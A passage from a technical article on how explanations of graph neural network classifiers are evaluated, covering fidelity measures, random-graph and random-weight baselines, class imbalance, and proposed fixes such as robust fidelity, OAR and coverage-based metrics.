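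If an explanation scores higher than random graphs with the same number of edges but about the same as its own rewired copies, and those copies vary enough, its node degrees account for its score. We still learn something about the classifier, but the researcher should describe the explanation as a pattern of degrees, not as the specific graph drawn.

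## Does the same problem affect explanations of single predictions?

Yes, but the random control is different. An instance-level explanation is a fragment of a real graph, so the fair comparison is with a random fragment of the same graph that has the same number of nodes or edges. If the classifier gives most fragments the same label, nearly any fragment of a graph with that label will look like a good explanation.

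### The two fidelity measures

Suppose a classifier assigns graph $G$ to class $c$, and an explainer selects the subgraph $S$ as the reason. Researchers usually judge $S$ by two numbers:

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = p_c(G) - p_c(S)$$

Here $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the explanation. Fidelity⁺ is the probability lost by removing the explanation, so a good explanation has a high value. Fidelity⁻ is the probability lost by keeping only the explanation, so a good one has a low value. The names "removal loss" and "keep-only loss" are easier to tell apart. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of nine explanation methods, uses the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Papers average both numbers over many graphs.

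The toy classifier from the nitromethane example gives nitrobenzene a non-mutagen probability of 0.77. Suppose an explainer selects the ring of six carbons as the explanation. The ring alone scores 0.95 and the leftover nitro group scores 0.09, so the removal loss is 0.68 and the keep-only loss is −0.18. The keep-only loss is negative because the classifier gives the ring a higher non-mutagen probability than the whole molecule.

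Both measures depend on the size of the explanation. An explainer that selects the entire graph has a keep-only loss of zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explanations that select the same share of the input.

### How explainers compare with random selection

In a revised version of their survey, Yuan and colleagues also ran the best-known test with a control that gave each edge a random importance score. They tested seven methods, the newest from 2021, on six datasets, with each explanation covering about 30% of the input. The table shows some of the results for BBBP (molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier) and two synthetic datasets.

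| Method | BBBP, removal loss | BBBP, keep-only loss | BA-2Motifs, removal loss | BA-2Motifs, keep-only loss | BA-Shapes, removal loss | BA-Shapes, keep-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| SubgraphX | 0.452 | −0.017 | 0.864 | 0.069 | 0.317 | −0.079 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.106 | 0.165 | 0.497 | 0.534 | 0.293 | −0.002 |
| PGExplainer | 0.146 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.202 | 0.066 |
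| DeepLIFT | 0.304 | 0.000 | 0.216 | 0.418 | 0.041 | 0.279 |

Most methods beat the random control. Across all datasets, methods did worse than the control in 7 of 41 comparisons on removal loss and in 1 of 41 on keep-only loss. DeepLIFT, a method from image recognition, did worse than random selection on BA-Shapes by both measures and on BA-2Motifs by removal loss. Yuan and colleagues think this is because DeepLIFT ignores the structure of the graph.

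Comparison with random edges also shows that some seemingly high scores are barely better than random. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's removal loss was 0.497, while random edges scored 0.490. On the five datasets where the classifier labels whole graphs, GNNExplainer's removal loss was never more than 0.011 above random. GNNExplainer did better on BA-Shapes, where the classifier labels single nodes.

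Yuan and colleagues use the same test to defend the measures, arguing that fidelity must work because most explainers beat random selection on it. But the test can't fully support both conclusions, because when a method scores worse than random edges, either the method or the measure may be at fault. On BA-2Motifs, for example, PGExplainer has the best keep-only loss of any method but the second-worst removal loss.

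Rathee and colleagues used a simpler control for node classification, an explanation that selects nothing. They kept the features that an explainer had selected, replaced the rest with random values from the dataset, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. With the empty explanation, it stayed the same in 15% to 42% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. GradInput, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, matched the empty explanation to two decimal places in all 12 combinations. In the same benchmark, however, gradient-based methods did relatively well on graph classification, except with one type of network. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) recommends GradInput, which it calls Input×Gradient, for most graph tasks.

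Recent papers often leave out the random control, so there is little evidence on how newer explainers compare with it. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares seven explainers on ten datasets without a random control. Its score is the removal loss minus the keep-only loss, averaged over five size limits. With one of the paper's two networks, GNNExplainer scores 0.01 on MUTAG and the paper's own method, SeeExplainer, scores 0.64.

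A score of 0.01 might still be better than random. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, random edges scored between −0.05 and −0.18 on all six datasets. This is expected because a random 30% of a graph usually preserves less of the prediction than the other 70% does.

SeeExplainer's score is almost exactly the same at every size limit because the method produces one subgraph regardless of the limit. Chen and colleagues don't list the sizes of these subgraphs, so part of SeeExplainer's advantage could come from selecting more of the graph. A random control of matching size would show how much.

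*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) does include random edges as a baseline, but in a comparison of how closely explainers agree. It measures agreement by the cosine similarity of the explainers' edge scores. This measure needs a baseline because two unrelated sets of random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 on a large graph.

### How a default class makes fragments look sufficient

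There are 84 ways to choose six of nitrobenzene's nine atoms, and the toy classifier can score all of them. The carbon ring is one of 34 choices that lack either the nitrogen or both oxygens, and all 34 score 0.95 for non-mutagen. Another 30 score 0.84, which is still higher than the whole molecule's 0.77. About three-quarters of random choices therefore look more than sufficient, and the keep-only loss can't distinguish the ring from the 33 others that tie with it. The removal loss can, because only removing the ring leaves the nitro group on its own.

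Most nonmutagens in a dataset may have no nitro group to leave behind, in which case the removal loss doesn't help either. Suppose a classifier always gives a probability of 0 or 1, labels 100 mutagens and 100 nonmutagens correctly, and labels 95% of random fragments nonmutagen, whichever class they came from. Random fragments then have an average keep-only loss of 0.05 if they came from nonmutagens and 0.95 if they came from mutagens. The explainer's losses in the table are also hypothetical.

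| Class | Random fragments | Explainer's fragments | Share of the random loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmutagen | 0.05 | 0.03 | 40% |
| Mutagen | 0.95 | 0.25 | 74% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.14 | 72% |

The explainer's 0.03 for nonmutagens looks almost perfect, but it is only 0.02 better than random. Its real achievement is the 0.25 for mutagens, which looks much worse. (The last column is the baseline-corrected score, since every whole molecule scores 1 for its own class.)

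The overall average also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the molecules were nonmutagens, random fragments would average 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The explainer also scores 0.14 on the balanced set, so a paper reporting only the average could make random selection look like a good explainer.

The removal loss has the opposite problem. Removing any part of a nonmutagen without a nitro group usually leaves a nonmutagen, so every explanation has a removal loss near zero.

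The random scores for BA-2Motifs may be an example. Half of its graphs contain a house and half a five-node cycle. If the classifier put every damaged graph into one class, half the graphs would lose nearly all the probability of their original class and half would lose none, for an average near 0.5. The random control's scores of 0.490 and 0.539 are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with every damaged graph scoring about 0.5 for both classes. Only results by class could distinguish the two explanations.

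In one sense the keep-only loss is correct here. If the classifier labels everything without a nitro group a nonmutagen, nearly any fragment is sufficient for that label, so it is a mistake to credit the explainer for finding one.

### Fragments need their own baseline

The assumed 95% can't come from the published random baseline of 0.932 for Nonmutagen, because that figure describes whole random graphs. Fragments of real molecules contain pieces of real rings and chains, and elements in realistic proportions. Small fragments might even have a different default class. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mutagenic molecule reduced to a carbon and a chlorine. The classifier still calls that pair mutagenic, although it doesn't cause mutations.

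How the explanatory subgraph is extracted also matters. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, explain a network that classifies programs as malicious or benign. They measure how often it still gives the correct label when given only the explanatory subgraph. They build subgraphs from the same edge scores in two ways. One takes the highest-scoring edges from anywhere in the graph, which often leaves disconnected pieces. The other starts from the highest-scoring edge and grows a single connected piece. The second method nearly doubled the network's accuracy on GNNExplainer's subgraphs when they had less than 90% of the edges.

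Their data consists of 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs, so a network that classified every subgraph as malicious would be right 81% of the time. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GNNExplainer's disconnected subgraphs can't have reached much more than 50%. If the test programs had the same mix of classes, the network must have classified many malicious programs as benign when given only the disconnected subgraphs. Accuracy may have improved with connected subgraphs because they preserve the malicious code better, or only because the network tends to classify connected subgraphs as malicious. Putting random edges through both procedures would help distinguish these possibilities, but Shokouhinejad and colleagues report neither this control nor results by class.

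The same issue affects the test by Yuan and colleagues, because random edge scores usually select scattered edges. In a molecule with 20 bonds, six randomly chosen bonds include both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group only 8% of the time. A connected fragment that contains one of these bonds is much more likely to contain the other. SubgraphX always selects connected subgraphs, so some of its large lead over random selection may come from connectedness alone.

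The control also has to remove edges in the same way as the explainer's test does. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) kept GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and compared deleting edges from the graph with only blocking the messages they carry. In a graph convolutional network these can differ, because deletion also changes the node degrees that scale the remaining messages. The choice clearly changed the probability-based score in nine of 11 test settings, six in one direction and three in the other. (The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.)

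### Removing only a few edges at a time

Most proposed repairs deal with a related problem, which is that removing a large part of a graph leaves an out-of-distribution input that the classifier may handle badly. A nitro group on its own, for example, has only two bonds, while MUTAG's molecules average about 20. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, say that this problem is overlooked by GraphFramEx, a benchmark platform that reports both fidelity measures, and by similar platforms.

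They solve this by changing less of the graph. They remove each of the explanation's edges with a probability of 0.1, rather than removing all of them. Separately, they keep the whole explanation and remove each of the other edges with a probability of 0.1, rather than removing all of those. They repeat this 50 times and average the losses.

Suppose a classifier labels a molecule a mutagen only if both bonds of its one nitro group are present. If the explanation consists of those two bonds, at least one is deleted with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the removal loss is 0.19. The keep-only loss is 0 because the explanation stays intact. For a wrong explanation that contains neither bond, the removal loss is 0 and the keep-only loss is 0.19. The original measures would give 1 and 0 for the right explanation and 0 and 1 for the wrong one, provided the classifier applied its rule correctly to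 fragments. The robust version narrows the gap between the two explanations, but it runs the classifier only on graphs close to the original.

To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues took the known correct subgraph for each input, removed some of its edges and added wrong ones, then checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. The correlation with damage should be −1 for the removal loss and 1 for the keep-only loss. On MUTAG with a graph convolutional network, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.28 for the original measures, and −1.00 and 1.00 for the robust versions.

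The robust measures failed completely in one of the eight combinations of dataset and network, where the scores improved as the explanations got worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network generalised poorly in that case. The test also assumes that the classifier uses the subgraph that defines the class in the dataset, which the House-X experiment showed isn't always true.

None of this removes the effect of a default class. If a nonmutagen has no nitro group, removing edges can't create one, so both robust losses are 0 for any explanation. Zheng and colleagues' theory also has a default class, since their ideal classifier assigns every graph without a class-defining subgraph to the most common class. Their measures can still rank explainers by their performance on the other classes, but the default class adds the same near-zero losses for every explainer, which lowers the average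 loss.

### Changing the rest of the graph

Fang and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and randomly add or delete edges in the rest of the graph. If the explanation contains what matters, the prediction should barely change. Their method, OAR, also trains a second network on the dataset to recognise unusual graphs, and gives less weight to predictions on them. A faster version, SimOAR, drops this network and limits the changes to a small share of the edges.

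They ranked six explainers by how much of the known correct subgraph each one recovered, then counted how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each measure put in the same order. Random guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

| Dataset | Removing the rest of the graph | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 73% | 100% | 93% |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 67% | 93% | 86% |
| MNIST-sp (handwritten digits as graphs) | 33% | 93% | 93% |
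| Molecules | 73% | 100% | 80% |

On the molecules, OAR's advantage over the older method is four pairs. Fang and colleagues also scored randomly sampled subgraphs to check that their measure works beyond the six explainers. OAR's scores generally rose as samples contained more of the correct subgraph, but the older measures' scores fell as this share increased among samples that contained most of it.

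An earlier fix uses a generative model to complete the fragment into a realistic graph before running the classifier on it. Fang and colleagues point out that this can add evidence that wasn't in the fragment. In their data, molecules with chlorine often also contain a mutagenic amino group (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), so the generative model may add that group to a harmless fragment with chlorine.

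OAR reduces the distribution shift but does not correct the class imbalance. It compares probabilities only for the predicted class. If small changes rarely turn a nonmutagen into a mutagen, the prediction stays the same whichever fragment one keeps fixed, and every explanation of a nonmutagen gets a good score. Scoring a random fragment of the same molecule in the same way would reveal this.

### Retraining on reduced graphs

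A third approach is to remove edges and then fine-tune the classifier on the reduced graphs, as in GInX-Eval (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Removing informative edges should lower accuracy even after the classifier has adapted. The natural control is to remove the same number of edges at random and fine-tune in the same way.

Retraining addresses the distribution shift most directly, because the reduced graphs become training data. But it also changes the classifier, so the result measures how useful the edges are for the task more than how the original network used them. Zheng and colleagues object that users often can't retrain the network they want to explain. Retraining also risks leakage, because an explainer chooses edges according to the predicted class, and the retrained network may learn to infer that class from the pattern of missing edges.

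Retraining doesn't remove class imbalance either, and it may replace one default class with another. About two-thirds of the molecules in MUTAG are mutagens, so a classifier with no useful information could learn to predict "mutagen" every time and still be about 67% accurate, even if the original network's default was "nonmutagen". Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal this, with 100% for mutagens and 0% for nonmutagens.

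### Reporting fidelity by class

For each class, a paper should report the removal loss and the keep-only loss alongside the same losses for random selections from the same graphs. The random selections should be the same size as the explanation, and they should be connected if the explainer always produces connected subgraphs. If a single overall figure is needed, averaging the class results with equal weight stops the most common class from dominating it.

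Several random selections per graph are better than one, and the explainer should also be run more than once. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks that could distinguish different types of random graph perfectly. The importance that GNNExplainer gave to each node feature still varied substantially with the random seed, so a single run could beat the control by chance.

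For a default class, the losses should be measured in log-odds, as with whole graphs. Even then, an explainer may be unable to do better than random fragments. In the toy classifier, every all-carbon fragment already has the highest possible non-mutagen score, and no subgraph can show that a nitro group is missing. A more useful explanation would be the smallest addition that turns the molecule into a mutagen.

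## What can a random baseline not show?

An explanation graph that scores far above random graphs must contain something that the classifier responds to and random graphs rarely have. The baseline can't show what that feature is or whether real graphs have it.

The toy classifier from the nitromethane example responds mainly to atoms with oxygen neighbours. In a ring of six oxygen atoms, every atom has two oxygen neighbours and gets a 1, so the logits are 8 and 3 and the mutagen probability is 0.993, compared with 0.73 for nitromethane and 0.05 for any all-carbon graph. The ring obeys the valency rule and would easily beat a baseline of mostly carbon graphs, but a chemist would learn nothing from it about the mutagens in MUTAG, because it contains no nitrogen and so no nitro group.

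Beating random graphs is also a weak test of a method that searches. GNNInterpreter samples ten soft graphs per round and uses the gradient to guide every step. Some of the runs by Vasilcoiu and colleagues lasted 2,000 rounds, so each of those sampled 20,000 soft graphs. If such a search beats unselected random graphs, we know only that the search worked. If it doesn't, the search has failed, except perhaps on a default class, where random graphs already score near 1.

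### Does the similarity term keep explanations realistic?

Wang and Shen got a result similar to the oxygen ring when they dropped the cosine term from their objective. Their mutagen graphs then had higher logits but no nitro groups. The random baseline of 0.068 can't show which version is better, and ranking by score would favour the one without nitro groups.

How useful such a graph is depends on the question. It is little help to Wang and Shen, who want to know how the classifier classifies real molecules. But someone looking for the classifier's weaknesses would learn that it can label a graph with no nitro group a mutagen, just as the oxygen ring shows that the toy classifier doesn't require nitrogen. A similarity term that worked perfectly would hide these faults.

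The term may do very little in practice. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues removed it, the result changed for only one of their 20 seeds, and the logits for the other 19 were identical. (Their description of the setup mentions only five seeds.) For the seed that changed, the search ended with a positive logit when the term was included, but without it the search never reached the mutagen class and ended with a negative logit. The term therefore made one search succeed that would otherwise have failed, which is not the effect that Wang and Shen describe.

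The cosine term may have left the edges unchanged because a high cosine is too easy to reach. The two meaningless nonmutagen graphs in *GIN-Graph* have cosines above 0.9 and probabilities of nearly 100%. If most graphs have a cosine close to 1, the term can't affect the search much. It is still surprising that a term with a weight of 10 didn't change a single edge in 19 runs. The released code may differ from the published method here, as it does in other details. The only evidence that the term makes explanations realistic is a few printed examples for one class.

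### Rules about density and structure

*GIN-Graph* tries to exclude useless graphs more directly. It trains a generator to produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, while also raising the target class's probability. It then rejects any graph whose number of edges per node is more than three standard deviations from the class mean. For nonmutagens, the mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so the accepted range is about 0.99 to 1.25. Both useless graphs fall outside this range because one is nearly complete and the other is nearly a path.

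The same quantity determines the degree score in the cube-root formula for the validation score $v$:

$$d = e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the class mean and standard deviation. A path of ten atoms has 0.9 edges per node, which is five standard deviations below the mean. Even with perfect probability and similarity, its validation score would be 0.016.

The filter also excludes graphs that might be good explanations. A connected graph without a cycle has one fewer edge than nodes, so the filter rejects any with fewer than 84 atoms. A ring of six carbons passes, but its validation score can't exceed 0.29. A bare nitro group has 0.67 edges per node, so it could pass only if the range for mutagens were very different. The filter suits explanations that resemble whole molecules better than those that isolate the part that matters.

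In the published comparison, *GIN-Graph* widened the filter to five standard deviations and tried GNNInterpreter with 1,000 different settings. The averages below cover the 100 best graphs from each method.

| Class | GIN-Graph | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| Nonmutagen | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| House | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Star | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| Green cyclic | about 0 | about 0 |

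GIN-Graph scores higher on most classes, but the score was introduced with the method, and the comparison includes no random graphs. The score also doesn't match the researchers' own judgement. They call GIN-Graph's explanations for Green cyclic and Acyclic acceptable, yet even the ten best for each class average only 0.007 and 0.004.

Another approach, used by MAGE (Yu and Gao, 2025), is to build explanations from realistic motifs, which are small recurring structures such as those found in molecules. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that generators constrained this way can still produce graphs unlike the data. Other methods, such as PAGE, select subgraphs that already occur in the dataset. These structures are real, but the classifier may not use them, even if they are common in a class.

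### Is the most confident graph typical?

All the generators above look for a graph that the classifier labels with high confidence. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) dispute in *GNNAnatomy* that such a graph represents the class. A classifier may have learned some patterns only partly, so it gives real graphs with those patterns a probability of, say, 0.6. A search for the highest score may miss them. A single graph also can't represent a class whose members differ widely in structure.

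Their alternative starts from the real graphs. For each one, they count 29 kinds of connected subgraph with three to five nodes, called graphlets, and convert the counts to frequencies. They then train a one-layer model to predict the GNN's class probabilities from these frequencies. The main explanation for a class is the graphlet with the highest average contribution to the one-layer model's score across the graphs in that class. Because the method generates no new graphs, its explanation can't depend on graphs unlike those in the data.

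On BA-2Motifs, the method selected a triangle for the house class and the whole five-node cycle for the other class. Lu and colleagues note that this GNN might label any graph containing a triangle as a house. For the Reddit discussions, where GNNInterpreter's graphs were close to random, they found a star with an extra branch.

However, the star may describe the threads better than it describes the classifier. The simple model can match the GNN's output by using any graphlet that is more common in one class, even if the GNN relies on something else. Random graphs would help because they could break the link between the graphlet and the other features of real threads.

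The MUTAG result needs even more caution. Lu and colleagues say their explanation identifies a six-atom ring with nitro and amino groups. But they removed all node features before training, so their GNN had no information about which atoms were nitrogen or oxygen. MUTAG's graphs also leave out hydrogen, which reduces an amino group to a single atom with no distinctive structure. The method may have found a ring and a forked structure, but the chemical names come from the researchers' knowledge of the dataset.

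### How much of a class do the explanations cover?

Saha and Bandyopadhyay propose a measure for a whole set of explanation graphs. Take the real graphs that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and let $M(G)$ record which explanation, if any, graph $G$ belongs with. The sufficiency risk is

$$SR_c = E\Big[\big(f_c(G) - E[f_c(G) \mid M(G)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $f_c(G)$ is the class score and the inner expectation is the average score of all graphs with the same $M(G)$. The risk is therefore the variation in scores that remains once we know which explanation each graph belongs with. It is zero if that information determines the score.

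Nobody can observe which explanation the classifier associates with a graph. Saha and Bandyopadhyay instead assign each graph to the explanation with the nearest embedding, provided that the distance $D$ is at most $r$. The coverage, $\mathrm{Cov}(r)$, is the share of the class's graphs that are close enough to some explanation. They prove that

$$SR_c \le L^2\, E\big[D^2\, \mathbf{1}\{D \le r\}\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1-\mathrm{Cov}(r)\big)$$

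The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{D \le r\}$ is 1 for covered graphs and 0 for the rest. The constant $L$ is set so that the scores of two embeddings a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$. The ¼ is the largest possible variance of a score between 0 and 1. The bound is tightest at $r = 1/(2L)$.

The bound requires a known limit $L$, which is easy to calculate when the last layer is linear. Applying the bound to the classifier's true associations also requires that, once the true association is known, the nearest-embedding assignment provides no further information about the score. Saha and Bandyopadhyay argue that this holds because the assignment uses only embeddings. This is doubtful, because the embedding also determines the score.

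At the recommended radius, even 100% coverage guarantees only that the risk is at most ¼, which is true of any explanations. This is because $L^2r^2$ equals ¼ there, so a graph just inside the radius adds as much to the bound as an uncovered graph does. A stronger guarantee requires graphs to lie well inside the radius, which coverage doesn't measure.

The sufficiency risk also needs its own baseline. If a classifier scores every graph in a class between 0.9 and 1, the variance of those scores can't exceed 0.0025, even with no explanations. A low sufficiency risk is only impressive if it is clearly below that variance.

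Coverage is still useful for describing how closely explanations resemble the class. In one experiment, each graph was a random network with a star, lollipop, grid or tree attached. For each class, Saha and Bandyopadhyay compared five examples of the correct shape with five random networks. The correct shapes had higher scores and higher coverage in three classes. In the fourth, the random networks scored higher but had much lower coverage.

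They suspected that the classifier chose this class whenever a graph contained no good evidence for the other three shapes. To check, they gave it a second type of random graph, and it assigned those to the same class with high confidence. The correct shape would therefore fail a random baseline for this class, and it should fail if the classifier doesn't rely on that shape. The shape scores well on coverage because it resembles the class's graphs, which is a separate question from whether the classifier relies on it.

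Coverage can also reveal missing patterns. In a second experiment, each class contained graphs with either of two shapes. Explanation sets with one shape and sets with both had similar average scores, but the sets with both covered many more graphs. A random baseline can't reveal the missing shape, because every graph in the one-shape set could easily beat it.

On real data, the measure distinguishes methods with similar scores. The table shows the results for ten MUTAG explanations per class, with 95% margins for coverage.

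| Method | Mutagen score | Mutagen coverage | Nonmutagen score | Nonmutagen coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.966 | 0.773 ± 0.117 | 1.000 | 0.885 ± 0.185 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.987 | 0.411 ± 0.117 | 1.000 | 0.599 ± 0.185 |
| PAGE | 0.992 | 0.778 ± 0.117 | 0.926 | 0.823 ± 0.185 |

GNNInterpreter has the lowest coverage for both classes, but its margins overlap with those of other methods except in the mutagen class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the gap to GNNInterpreter's disconnected and chemically invalid graphs. XGNN follows the valency rule, and PAGE selects connected pieces of real molecules.

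High coverage is sometimes easy to achieve. On a dataset of film collaborations, each of GNNInterpreter's ten graphs for one class covered the same 97.6% of the real graphs, so an ordinary random graph might too, but the published results don't include that control. Saha and Bandyopadhyay did test 1,000 sets of ten random points in another classifier's embedding space, and many of these sets had high coverage and little overlap.

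A correct explanation can also have low coverage. *GIN-Graph* reports that the bare figures from the Motif dataset, such as House, lie far from the whole graphs in embedding space. But the classifier clearly needs these figures, because removing them reduced its accuracy from over 99% to under 0.2% for every class. So an exact copy of House might cover few of the House graphs.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

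If we know the correct explanation, we can measure how far a generated graph is from it. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) does this with graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. It averages the distance from each correct graph to the nearest generated graph. This measure assumes that the classifier learned the intended rule, but Wang and Shen's House-X experiment shows that it may not have.

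GNNInterpreter's explanation for House-X had a class probability of 1 but didn't match the real figure. Wang and Shen compared the two and guessed that the classifier relied on a rule both satisfied, in which red and orange nodes have three neighbours, none of them purple, and green and blue nodes have four neighbours of different colours. If they were right, other figures that follow the rule should also be misclassified as House-X.

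The eight false figures described earlier were a test of this guess. Overall, the classifier gave the House-X label to 66% of the graphs with a false figure, compared with 99.8% of those with the real one. No random baseline could have shown this, because random graphs almost never contain such figures. The explanation led to a specific prediction about new inputs, and that prediction could have been wrong.

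A useful control would be a set of similar figures that break the rule. Wang and Shen didn't include one, but the incomplete figures in the class Others partly substitute for it. The classifier's high accuracy suggests that it usually rejects these figures, so it doesn't accept just any dense, coloured figure as House-X.

The same test for Complete-4 was less successful. Wang and Shen proposed that every node must have three neighbours of different colours. Six false figures that followed this rule got average Complete-4 probabilities between 0.587 and 0.598, compared with 0.993 for the real figure. A seventh also followed the rule but got only 0.0004. Wang and Shen conclude that their analysis was correct, but the seventh figure shows that the rule is incomplete.

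Some of these errors may come from the architecture. Suppose a false figure repeats the four colours of Complete-4 and gives each node one neighbour in each of the other three colours. A message-passing GNN then computes the same values for its nodes as for those of the real figure, except for effects that spread from the base graph. The rewired six-atom molecule in the earlier example had the same score as the original for the same reason. The nearly equal averages for the six false figures fit this explanation. If it is right, one could have predicted the mistake from GNN theory, without an explanation graph.

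The test also depends on someone being able to read a rule from the explanation. Vasilcoiu and colleagues couldn't repeat the test because their graphs scored 1.0 but were too large and hard to interpret. An explanation can therefore score higher than every random graph and still be useless for predicting what the classifier will do next.

### Random weights instead of random graphs

Another control keeps the explanation method the same and replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the classifier learned. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists this kind of sensitivity to the model as a basic check for explainers, where lower similarity between the two explanations is better.

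*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known version, and it studied heat maps that mark the pixels an image classifier supposedly relies on. Some types of map looked much the same after the researchers randomised the network's weights, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps again.

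Researchers have since used random weights to test sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features that people try to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated ratings of how interpretable the features were turned out similar for trained and random models. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

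| Control | What it replaces | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | The explanation graph | Most graphs from the null model would score as high |
| Random weights | The classifier's trained weights | The method and the architecture would produce the same explanation without training |
| Shuffled labels | The labels used in training | The explanation would be the same whatever the classifier had learned to predict |

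Neither Wang and Shen nor Vasilcoiu and colleagues report a random-weight control for GNNInterpreter. To run one, a researcher would use the same search settings and seeds for the trained classifier and the random-weight one, and recalculate the average embeddings for the latter. If both searches produced similar graphs, the likely cause would be the size limit, the connectivity term or the starting values.

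The researcher should compare the graphs generated for the trained and untrained classifiers, rather than their scores, because a search might reach a high score on an untrained classifier too. GNNInterpreter's graphs vary between seeds even when the classifier stays the same, so randomizing the weights has to change the graphs more than changing the seed does.

An explanation can pass this control and still be wrong. The oxygen ring would probably pass, since other weights would favour other atoms, but it looks nothing like a real mutagen. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure in GNNs that produce an explanation with each prediction. Many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. Such explanations come from trained weights and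 would presumably change if the weights did, so a random-weight control could easily miss the problem.
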